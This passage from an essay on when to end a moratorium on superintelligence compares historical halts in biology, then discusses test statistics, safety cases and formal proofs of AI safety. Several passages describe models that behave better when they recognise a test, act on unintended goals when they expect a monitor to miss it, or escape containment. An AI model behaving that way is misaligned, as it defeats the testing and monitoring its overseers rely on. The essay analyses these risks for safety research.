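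The evidence of safety came later. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA couldn't turn it into a pathogen. NIH lowered most containment requirements in December 1978 and exempted some experiments altogether. Talbot writes in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that NIH then revised the rules about every three months. Berg reports that biologists have since done hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented hazard to public health.

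Some critics distrusted the people judging whether the research was safe. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought NIH had a conflict of interest because it regulated research it paid for (the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*). In an opinion piece in Grist, a critic named Wright accuses scientists of designing the government's safety tests to reassure people. In a transcript Wright cites, one participant says that testing with known pathogens would make more scientific sense but be a political mistake. Some test animals still developed tumours. If Wright's accusation is right, those tests deserve little weight, but the decades of uneventful use are much better evidence of safety than any one test.

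Asilomar also left out the public. The history *Asilomar Goes Underground* points out that the scientists there mostly discussed how the research should proceed, not whether it should. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, asked for its own six-month halt on the riskier work. It appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed. This is probably the closest any of the four cases came to the "strong public buy-in" that the Statement on Superintelligence requires.

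### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters hoped to learn which mutations to watch for in nature, while critics feared that an escaped virus would start a pandemic.

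In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause would last until the government had studied the risks and benefits and adopted a policy, whatever the study found. Officials commissioned a long analysis, which mostly compared experiments with one another because the data on laboratory accidents were too poor to estimate how likely an escape was.

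Funding resumed in December 2017 under a new framework. A government panel would consider whether a project's benefits justified its risks and whether researchers could answer the same question with a safer method. This test resembles the threshold reading, but without a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Only a few projects reached the panel.

Covid-19 revived the dispute, since some people think the virus came from a laboratory. A stricter policy was due to start on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to end funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. NIH gave institutions until 30 June to review their projects (Elliott, 2025). Officials took more than 14 months to replace the policy.

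Unlike the 2014 pause, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits some research "in any circumstance" because officials conclude that its benefits clearly don't outweigh the risks. The policy lists seven kinds of prohibited outcome, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, and applies the list to any biological agent. Borderline projects may still get funding after an independent body reviews them, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. The policy doesn't describe any evidence that would lift the prohibition, which makes sense if the government is sure of its conclusion, but makes the prohibition a ban rather than a moratorium.

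Even the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could turn out too lax or too strict, because so much is unclear. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the controversy, quotes him and reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which is unlikely to cause the sudden pandemic that critics of this research fear most, because it spreads slowly and is treatable. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026 and that some fear it will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

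### Heritable genome editing

Changing an embryo's DNA affects the resulting child and that child's descendants. In December 2015, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), a statement by the 12 organisers of an international summit in Washington, set two conditions for doing this in patients. Scientists first had to resolve "the relevant safety and efficacy issues", weighing risks, benefits and alternatives, and there had to be "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The organisers included Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter.

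The Statement on Superintelligence has almost the same structure, with one condition for experts and another for the public. But the summit also required efficacy, which makes it closer to FLI's 2023 letter. It was also clearer than the Statement about which research could continue. Scientists could edit embryos in the laboratory as long as nobody used them to start a pregnancy.

The summit's organisers didn't specify how to test whether either of its conditions had been met. They didn't say how low the rate of editing errors had to be, who would decide whether a societal consensus existed, or whether that consensus had to cover one country or the world. They could only ask the academies to set up a forum and revisit the question regularly.

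In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. There are safer ways to avoid passing on HIV, so the girls had little to gain. A Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years. The second summit opened in Hong Kong the week of his announcement. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) refers back to the 2015 conditions and says that the risks were still too great for clinical trials, but that it was time to define a route towards them.

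In May 2025, three organisations that represent gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. A fixed term is easier to administer than a requirement for consensus, because everybody knows when it ends, but ten years may be too short to establish safety or longer than necessary. By the end of that year, at least two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, were working towards it. Preventive had raised about $30 million and said it wanted to find out whether the technique could be made safe before anyone used it. The practical obstacle in the United States is a budget provision, which Congress has to keep renewing, that stops the FDA from considering applications for trials.

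Even a willing regulator would have trouble with the safety condition. Studies of animals and laboratory embryos can reveal many editing errors, but some effects might appear only in adults or their children. Heritable editing has no equivalent of the weakened *E. coli*, because researchers cannot confine a person to a laboratory for 60 years to watch for such effects. The strict reading would therefore rule it out permanently. The threshold reading could allow it if a regulator accepted indirect evidence and specified how much was enough.

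### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) says that nobody can make one yet and that doing so is probably at least a decade away.

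The 38 authors, some of whom had hoped to create mirror bacteria, fear that such bacteria could evade much of the immune system, which recognises germs partly by the shape of their molecules. Viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect them. In the worst case, mirror bacteria could spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. The authors want nobody to create mirror life "unless compelling evidence emerges" that it wouldn't pose "extraordinary dangers". This is a threshold reading with a strong standard of proof. It would allow mirror life with ordinary dangers, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build it.

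They think the solution from Asilomar doesn't work here. Scientists could make mirror bacteria that depend on a nutrient missing from nature, but the bacteria might evolve to survive without it, and someone who had them could remove the dependence fairly easily. Mirror antibiotics would protect some patients, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean, so an escape would cause unavoidable harm.

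Scientists can still gather evidence without building the organism, for example by testing how immune systems respond to individual mirror proteins, which can't reproduce. Adamala and colleagues want this research to continue, along with work on mirror molecules as drugs. Strong immune responses would be reassuring, but it is unclear how many such results would count as "compelling" or who would decide.

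More scientists, funders and policymakers have since signed a similar statement, according to Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat*. A footnote in the 2026 American policy extends its funding ban to creating mirror organisms, as Wain-Hobson notes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. But Huxiu reports that no government has outlawed the research and scientists disagree about whether to ban it now.

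### Which conditions can anyone meet?

| Halt | Condition for resuming | Who decides | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Better evaluation of the hazards, or adequate containment | The scientists, then NIH | Little during the halt, much more afterwards | Most work resumed after seven months |
| Gain-of-function, 2014 | A study of risks and benefits, and a new policy | The US government | Comparisons of risk from weak accident data | Funding resumed after three years |
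| Gain-of-function, 2025 | A new policy | The US government | No agreed test of safety | A funding ban with no stated end |
| Heritable editing, 2015 | Safety and efficacy resolved, and societal consensus | Nobody in particular | Laboratory and animal studies | Still in place, but He broke it |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Compelling evidence against extraordinary danger | Nobody in particular | Studies of mirror molecules | Still in place |

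The conditions people have met were tasks, such as designing containment or writing a policy. It is much harder to recognise when a society has reached consensus. Scientists can reach consensus, as they did at the Falmouth workshop, but the experts there had a narrow question about one strain of bacteria. The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence would need to break "safely and controllably" into similarly narrow questions before a consensus could end their moratorium.

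Recombinant DNA also turned out to be fairly harmless, so its history can't show whether a seven-month pause followed by containment would have been enough for a dangerous technology. It does show that a field can survive a halt. Even before the moratorium, some scientists complained about the drawbacks of caution. At a meeting in 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that people trying to control cancer ought to "accept some risk", according to the history *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

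AI would be harder to halt. The biologists of 1974 mostly worked at universities. Stanford applied for a patent on gene splicing during the moratorium, but the first big company in the field, Genentech, wasn't founded until 1976. Berg himself doubts that the Asilomar model suits disputes in which people have strong economic interests or irreconcilable values, and AI involves both. Mirror bacteria are easier to give up than AI, because chemists can make most of the useful molecules in other ways, while frontier models already earn their developers billions of dollars.

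Halting AI development would involve fewer developers, since only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, while many laboratories could splice genes. But NIH funded most American recombinant DNA research and could withdraw the money from anyone who broke the rules. No single funder has that power over AI companies in the United States and China. When Anthropic decided in November 2026 to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, its competitors were free to continue.

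Containment is probably the most important difference. A weakened bacterium was useful to a biologist even if it never left the laboratory, but an AI company makes money by connecting its model to millions of customers. A developer can test a model on isolated computers first, but this protects outsiders only if the isolation works and nobody steals the weights. A stolen copy runs as well as the original, and whoever has it can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Adamala and colleagues fear someone would similarly remove the safeguards from a mirror bacterium.

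## Can testing show that an AI system's harms will be rare and avoidable?

Developers who keep a new model contained can at least test it before release. Testing is good at revealing common failures. If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 50, a few hundred test conversations will almost certainly include an example. But when a failure could kill many people, the acceptable rate is far lower, and confirming such a low rate takes far more tests.

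### How many tests are enough?

Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it gets through n tests without failing is (1 − p)^n. Engineers often want 95% confidence, which means that a system with an unacceptable failure rate should have at most a 5% chance of passing by luck. They therefore need

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

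After n tests without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate p, using ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p.

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company would have to drive self-driving cars 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier. This would take 12.5 years with a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the cars had some fatal crashes but were 20% safer than human drivers, the company would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet,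 to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it.

Showing that software meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 342,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli looked for shortcuts and found that none worked for software this reliable.

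One shortcut is to extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as programmers fix its bugs. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for an aircraft after 23 fixes. But the 23rd bug would show up so rarely that finding it would take more than 300,000 years.

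Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority's output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Developers who use one AI model to check another may have the same problem, particularly if both models were trained on similar data.

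Aviation's numerical target excluded software faults, as Littlewood and Strigini noted in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). Regulators relied on good engineering practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini complained in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that there was still little hard evidence of how much good practice helps.

The limits of testing vary from system to system. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. A nuclear shutdown system may need only a few lines of code, while air traffic control needs a huge network of programs. A frontier model has billions of learned parameters, so its reliability is surely among the harder ones to quantify.

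The method does not work for global catastrophes. Confirming that the annual risk is no higher than one in 100 million would take 300 million years without a catastrophe. A company can speed up its road tests by adding cars, but this test cannot be sped up that way because there is only one world to observe. Ten years without a catastrophe would rule out only an annual risk above about 26%, by the exact formula.

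### Waymo's cars

By June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had covered more than 270 million miles. The company found that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). That difference is too large to be due to chance. As a rough estimate, at the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's report, human drivers would have caused about 208 reported injuries over that distance, and an 82% cut would leave about 37.

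Deaths are much harder to compare. At the national rate, about three people would have died over the same distance, so even zero deaths would not quite be enough to show that Waymo's cars are no deadlier than human drivers. A single death would raise the distance needed to show this from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

For injuries, Waymo can satisfy the threshold reading if the threshold is the danger from ordinary drivers. But its evidence came from driving on public roads with nobody at the wheel, so a regulator who had demanded that evidence before allowing such driving would never have got it. Kalra and Paddock anticipated this problem and recommended pilot projects and rules that regulators would revise as results came in.

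A good average can also hide strange failures. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a section closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries, and its cars kept running on city streets.

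Waymo could avoid harm after deployment because the failures were visible, each car could hurt only a few people, and the company could take every car off the freeway at once. Repairs can take longer than removing the cars. By the end of the month, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, and one still had no fix, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

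### Why general-purpose models are harder to test

AI developers can test their systems faster than car makers can, running millions of automated conversations in the time it takes to drive a car across a continent. But the rule of three relies on assumptions that suit cars much better than chatbots.

One assumption behind using tests to predict harm is that the tests resemble real use. Waymo's cars do one job in places the company has chosen, but people use a general-purpose model for almost anything and connect it to tools its developer has never seen. Some also look for failures on purpose. If one prompt in a billion makes a model explain how to build a weapon, ordinary users may never type it, but once somebody finds it and posts it online, anyone can use it.

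The system also has to stay the same for test results to keep applying. Developers replace their models every few months and often change them in between. Waymo updates its software too, but the driving task stays much the same, so miles driven with older versions remain fairly good evidence about new ones. A new AI model may be able to do things its predecessor couldn't, and the old tests won't have measured those abilities.

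Test results are also a reliable guide to ordinary use only if the system doesn't behave better because it is being tested. A car's brakes work the same way in a test as on the road, but an AI model may pick up clues that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Suppose that a model passes a million tests, but recognised 99% of them as tests and would have behaved well in those even if it behaves badly elsewhere. Only the other 10,000, which the developer may not be able to identify, provide evidence about ordinary use, so the bound on the model's failure rate is 3 in 10,000 rather than 3 in a million.

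Finally, testers need a reliable way to detect failures. Littlewood and Strigini point out that faster computers have made huge simulated tests practical, but engineers then have to worry about whether they can trust the test equipment and whatever judges the answers. An automated judge that misses one bad answer in ten at random only slightly distorts the failure statistics, but if it always misses a certain kind of bad answer, it will never detect that kind, however many tests are run.

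In 2026, AI agents acted outside the limits their developers had set, and the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models were becoming harder to oversee.

### Which harms can people still stop?

Developers don't need to make failures extremely rare if people can reliably catch them. Suppose a model does something dangerous in at most one task in 1,000, and a monitor misses at most one dangerous action in 1,000. If these failures are independent, a dangerous action gets past the monitor at most once in a million tasks. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take three million tests, while testing the model and the monitor separately would take only about 3,000 each.

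This is the best statistical argument for making harms avoidable as well as rare. But it again assumes independence, which is least likely in the cases that matter most. A model wouldn't try to hide a random mistake, but a model pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend might act on that goal mainly when it predicts that the monitor will miss it. The chance of a miss could then be close to 100%.

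Bishop, a software safety researcher at City University, London, argues that engineers can claim more safety for a system if they count outside safeguards and the repair of faults once they appear. If a program has ten dangerous faults, and engineers permanently fix each one the first time it causes a failure, there will be at most ten failures however long the program runs. If outside safeguards stop nine failures in ten from becoming accidents, engineers should expect about one accident. That may be tolerable for a driverless car, but repairs are no use against extinction, because nobody would be left to make them.

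Whether an AI harm is avoidable also depends on how the developer releases the model. A developer that runs a model only on its own computers can watch for misuse, change the model or switch it off, but it loses all three options once it publishes the weights.

Some harms are hard to avoid because they are slow. If a model gradually weakens its users' judgement or makes a profession disappear, people may argue for years about whether the harm is happening and whether AI is causing it. By then, switching off the model may not bring back the skills or the jobs.

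On the strict reading, the possibility that someone will steal or publish the weights may be enough to forbid development. On the threshold reading, developers would have to show that unavoidable harms are unlikely enough, which they can't do by testing alone.

### What if the safety argument is wrong?

Tests can't confirm that risks are very low, so developers have to argue that they are. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer might conclude from one that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion, but the chance of a mistake in the argument is far higher than that.

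Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to take this into account. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The safety case provides only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose that this is one in a billion, that there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is unsound, and that the chance of a catastrophe would then be one in 1,000. The total is

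0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

The real risk is therefore about one in a million, 1,000 times the figure in the safety case, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Even a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be too optimistic. One study estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.

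People make mistakes even when the stakes are enormous. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. They had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium, so the bomb released the energy of 15 million tons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

Physicists later made a mistake in arguing that a new particle collider on Long Island would not destroy the Earth. Some people feared it would create "strange matter" that would convert the planet into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, based on the fact that cosmic rays had caused similar natural collisions for billions of years without destroying the stars. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark, now FLI's president, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument.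 Observers can only live on a planet that has survived, so they could see much the same evidence even if such disasters were common.

Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. The collider was probably safe, but its operators had relied on a flawed argument for five years. The argument that AI must be safe because it hasn't killed everyone yet has the same flaw.

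*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that a black hole from the larger collider near Geneva would destroy the Earth. No human argument is reliable enough to justify such a number, but the case for safety had several parts. Physicists argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and Earth would already have trapped charged black holes made by cosmic rays. If that was wrong too, dangerous black holes would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

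Backup arguments like these are the best remedy. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. Ord and colleagues also recommend having separate groups repeat the calculations, letting a "red team" try to demonstrate the danger, and checking whether the same method correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. AI developers can do all of this. If they argued in a safety case that catastrophes were nearly impossible, but their method failed to predict the incidents of 2026, the safety case would deserve little trust.

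The problem is probably worse for AI than for colliders. Suppose a developer estimates the annual risk of catastrophe from a superintelligence at one in 100 million, but the safety case has a 1% chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, the annual risk is 1%. The total annual risk is then about one in 10,000, which is 10,000 times the developer's estimate. These inputs are guesses, but getting the total anywhere near one in 100 million would take extraordinary confidence that the safety case is right or that no catastrophe would follow if it were wrong. Mathematical proof might reduce some kinds of error, though a proof can start from the wrong assumptions.

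Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil. Nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could, so holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two risks cancel out. Philosophers have a related worry called Pascal's mugging, in which someone can demand almost anything by describing a terrible enough outcome, however improbable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) accepts that this is a real difficulty for tiny probabilities but argues that it doesn't arise for AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

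### Tegmark and Ball

Those probabilities differ widely. In a debate on The Cognitive Revolution in late 2025, Tegmark put the chance of losing control of superintelligence above 90% unless governments impose something like drug regulation. Dean Ball put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people within ten years at about 0.01%. He later said he had made the number up on the spot because he doesn't consider the concept serious. Even Ball's figure works out to about one in 100,000 per year, which is 1,000 times the one-in-100-million risk discussed above.

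Ball's repeated objection that nobody can prove a negative defeats only the strict reading. Tegmark was defending the threshold reading, since he wants companies to show that harms are "small enough to be acceptable". He thinks a law could list outcomes society won't accept, such as the overthrow of the government, without defining superintelligence. Each company would then have to make a quantitative case that its system won't cause them.

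A stronger objection from Ball is that researchers have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence, in a constrained setting, to learn whether it is safe. He also thinks a ban that let only an approved group do this would be dangerous, because it would give that group a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. He prefers the usual American sequence, in which companies release a technology, courts deal with the harms, and standards grow out of experience. He conceded that courts are little help with the worst risks, because no company could pay for a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage.

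Tegmark replied that learning from mistakes worked for fire and cars, but that one mistake with hydrogen bombs is too many and superintelligence would be even more dangerous. He wants developers to carry the burden of proof, as drug companies do, and to start small. In his example, a company with a new drug for pregnant women should try it on a few of them before selling it to millions. He expects nobody could make a safety case for superintelligence today, and he would happily wait 20 years for one.

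His comparison with drugs has two weaknesses. By the rule of three, drug trials establish much less than he needs. Regulators can accept this because a drug is likely to harm only the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it. A trial of a superintelligence would be small only if the system couldn't affect anyone outside the trial. Putting the burden of proof on companies also gives them a reason to look for evidence, but not a method for finding it.

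Ball's alternative has a worse problem in the extreme case, because people can learn from experience only if they survive it. Ball doubted that any leading company would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide hadn't known what it would do either. The arithmetic supports Tegmark here, since a careful and honest company could run a million tests and still miss a rare disaster.

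Ball and Tegmark were closer on what evidence would settle the matter. Ball became more worried about biological and cyber attacks after OpenAI's o1 model showed in 2024 that AI could reason through problems step by step, because he could then picture how a model might help cause a pandemic. He hasn't seen a comparable explanation of how AI would cause extinction. He predicted that if credible experts designed a test for that risk, the companies would probably run it without a law requiring them to. But the most informative test would need a system capable of causing extinction, which Tegmark doesn't want anyone to build.

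### Going in stages

Staged development, like the phased research proposed for gene drives, could partly satisfy both men. Developers would study each slightly more capable system in containment before building the next. Research could continue, as Ball wants, but nobody would go directly to superintelligence. Littlewood and Strigini similarly suggest less stringent requirements early in the life of software that nobody can prove safe enough. They add that people should openly treat this as a political decision about acceptable risk, instead of claiming more than the technical evidence supports.

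Testing in stages doesn't remove the risk. If each of ten stages has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that escapes containment, the whole programme has a nearly 10% chance of causing one. The later stages may also be more dangerous than the earlier ones suggest. A weak system might stay in its container because it can't get out, which shows little about what a stronger system would do if it could.

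Timing is also a problem. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, governments can easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it and resist change.

The legal scholar Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that the dilemma is real but that societies have often managed it. They have done well when a new technology causes a familiar harm, such as a known pollutant from a new factory. They have also done well with reactors and airliners, where a fairly small number of competent organisations build in several layers of protection and almost everyone agrees that strict control is needed. Governments have sometimes controlled risky research through its funding, before anyone could sell the results.

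Frontier AI has few developers, but it has no public funder that could stop them, and there is no general agreement on strict control. Parson lists AI among the loosely defined technologies that are hardest to manage, because the name covers so many activities and the risks depend heavily on how people use them. A law aimed at "AI" could easily restrict harmless programs and miss dangerous ones.

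The dilemma also applies differently to today's chatbots and to superintelligence. Governments know a fair amount about today's chatbots but would find it hard to withdraw them, because more than a billion people already use AI. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet and nobody depends on it, so governments could still forbid it fairly easily, but they would have to act on much weaker evidence.

Parson recommends acting early on incomplete knowledge, even at the risk of controlling too much, with rules that regulators can tighten or loosen as they learn. This approach suits staged development. A regulator could limit a hosted model to a few thousand users, study what goes wrong, then allow more users, much as California could let Waymo's cars back onto the freeway. Publishing a model's weights ends this process for that model, so it makes sense to require the strongest evidence before that step.

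## Can mathematical proof give the certainty that testing cannot?

A test shows what a program did with one input, but a proof can cover every input at once. For example, we know that a + b equals b + a for all whole numbers without trying every pair. Engineers have used proofs to reason about programs for decades, and some researchers want AI developers to do the same, because no realistic amount of testing can rule out a rare catastrophe.

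### A pump with a proven limit

A formal proof about a program starts from a description of the program and derives a claim about its behaviour, called a specification, through logical steps that are each simple enough for a computer to check.

Suppose that a hospital lets an AI system choose how much painkiller a patient gets, through a pump that should deliver at most 10 milligrams an hour. The pump's controller keeps a running total, T, and resets it to zero at the start of each hour. When the AI requests a dose r, the controller delivers

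d = min(r, 10 − T)

and adds d to T. The specification is that T never exceeds 10. T starts at 0, which is below the limit. If T is at most 10 before a request, then d is at most 10 − T, so the new total is at most 10 as well. No series of requests, however long, can therefore take T above 10.

The proof doesn't depend on how the AI works. The AI could be a neural network that nobody understands, or it could be trying to kill the patient, and T would still never exceed 10.

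But the patient could still get an overdose. The controller might deliver 10 milligrams just before two o'clock and another 10 just after. Or the AI might request −5 milligrams. The controller would then subtract 5 from the total, although no drug had left the patient, and could go on to deliver 15. In both cases the proof is correct, but the property it proves doesn't rule out an overdose. A better specification would prevent both overdoses, but somebody would have to think of them first.

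Other dangers lie outside the program. The motor might push out more than the controller requests, a pharmacist might load a stronger solution, or the patient might be a child. The AI might persuade a nurse to give an extra injection. NASA engineers used formal methods to rule out design errors in a computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but this did not prove that the parachute would work.

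### Is it impossible to prove an AI safe?

Some critics think that mathematics rules out proofs of AI safety. Their arguments start from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. If someone wrote a checker that could do this, someone else could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong.

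Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost anything people might want to know about what programs do. If some programs have a behavioural property, such as accepting only one password, and others lack it, no checker can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program has the property.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the same reasoning to harm in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021). They imagine a program that runs a harmless calculation and then, if the calculation ever finishes, harms people. Anyone who could always tell whether a program will harm people could therefore always tell whether a calculation finishes, which Turing showed to be impossible. They conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence, since it could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input.

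The theorem is correct, but the conclusion is too strong. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking a machine when it would do harm and allowing it to act otherwise. A stricter containment method could run only the programs that come with a proof of safety and refuse all others, including many harmless ones. It would need to be correct only about the programs it runs.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. They think a superintelligence restricted in this way couldn't help with problems like epidemics and poverty. They may be right, but computability theory doesn't settle how useful provable systems would be.

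The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that even if somebody built a safe superintelligence, nobody could prove that it was safe. He is right if "safe" means that no harm of any kind can follow, so a requirement to prove safety in that sense cannot be met. But engineers have already proved that some important programs are safe in a narrower sense, that they meet a stated specification. One such program is seL4, the core of an operating system. Ammann, who directs a British research programme, reports in its plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that components like seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter.

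### Would checking take too long?

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that verifying a powerful AI could take longer than the age of the universe. Yao constructs an AI that acts safely when a logical formula with yes-or-no variables is true and unsafely when it is false, so the AI is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for every combination of values. With 100 variables there are 2^100 combinations, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Nobody knows a method that is fast for every formula, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

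But many formulas are easy to solve. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) reports that by 2000, chip designers were routinely using programs that solve this kind of problem. Yao replies that the worst case is what matters, because a powerful AI would search for the rare inputs that defeat its safeguards. This is a good reason to demand safety on even the worst input, which a proof provides. But developers can avoid the programs that are hardest to verify by choosing one that is easy to verify, like the pump's controller.

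Yao also says that the problem remains if society tolerates one error in a billion, but the proof covers only error rates below 1 in 2^m. One in a billion is below that limit only if m is 29 or less, and then there are at most about 540 million inputs, which a computer could try one by one.

Yao also claims to have proved that safe AI systems are so rare among all possible ones that training will never find one. The proof fails because it assumes that a tiny change can always make a safe system unsafe, whereas a system with some safety margin stays safe if the change is small enough. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 random, very simple systems met the safety threshold.

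Yao ends with three options: limit AI to what people can verify, accept some risk that nobody can verify, or invent systems that are safe by construction. Supporters of provable safety would welcome the first or the third.

### Building only what people can prove

Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro want powerful computers to run only "proof-carrying code", programs that come with a proof that they meet a specification. Such a proof can be extremely hard to find but is easy to check. One checker that works for most of mathematics is only 300 lines long. An untrustworthy AI could therefore write both the program and the proof, as long as it had no control over the checker.

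This puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must supply an actual mathematical proof. Tegmark and Omohundro compare it to drug approval, except that the hardware would enforce the rule automatically. AI chips would not run unproven code, and DNA synthesisers and drones would not operate without a proof of safety. People would still decide the specifications, with help from AI.

Today's frontier models could hardly pass, because they are neural networks, which Tegmark and Omohundro think are too messy to verify. They want AI tools to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example, far simpler than a frontier model, in which a tool turned a small network that adds numbers into a Python program. His team then proved the program correct for all numbers. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that an AI might need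 human-level intelligence to turn its own knowledge into code, and some researchers think that would be too late.

They also call their plan the only path to controllable AI. They argue that because computers have a finite number of states, any safety property that has no proof can be violated. This is true in principle, but the shortest proof might be too long for anyone to write down, so a system could be safe even though nobody will ever prove it.

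*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader version with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is correct, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The co-authors, who include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Tegmark, want society to decide how much risk to accept, so the proposal fits the threshold reading despite the word "guaranteed" in its title.

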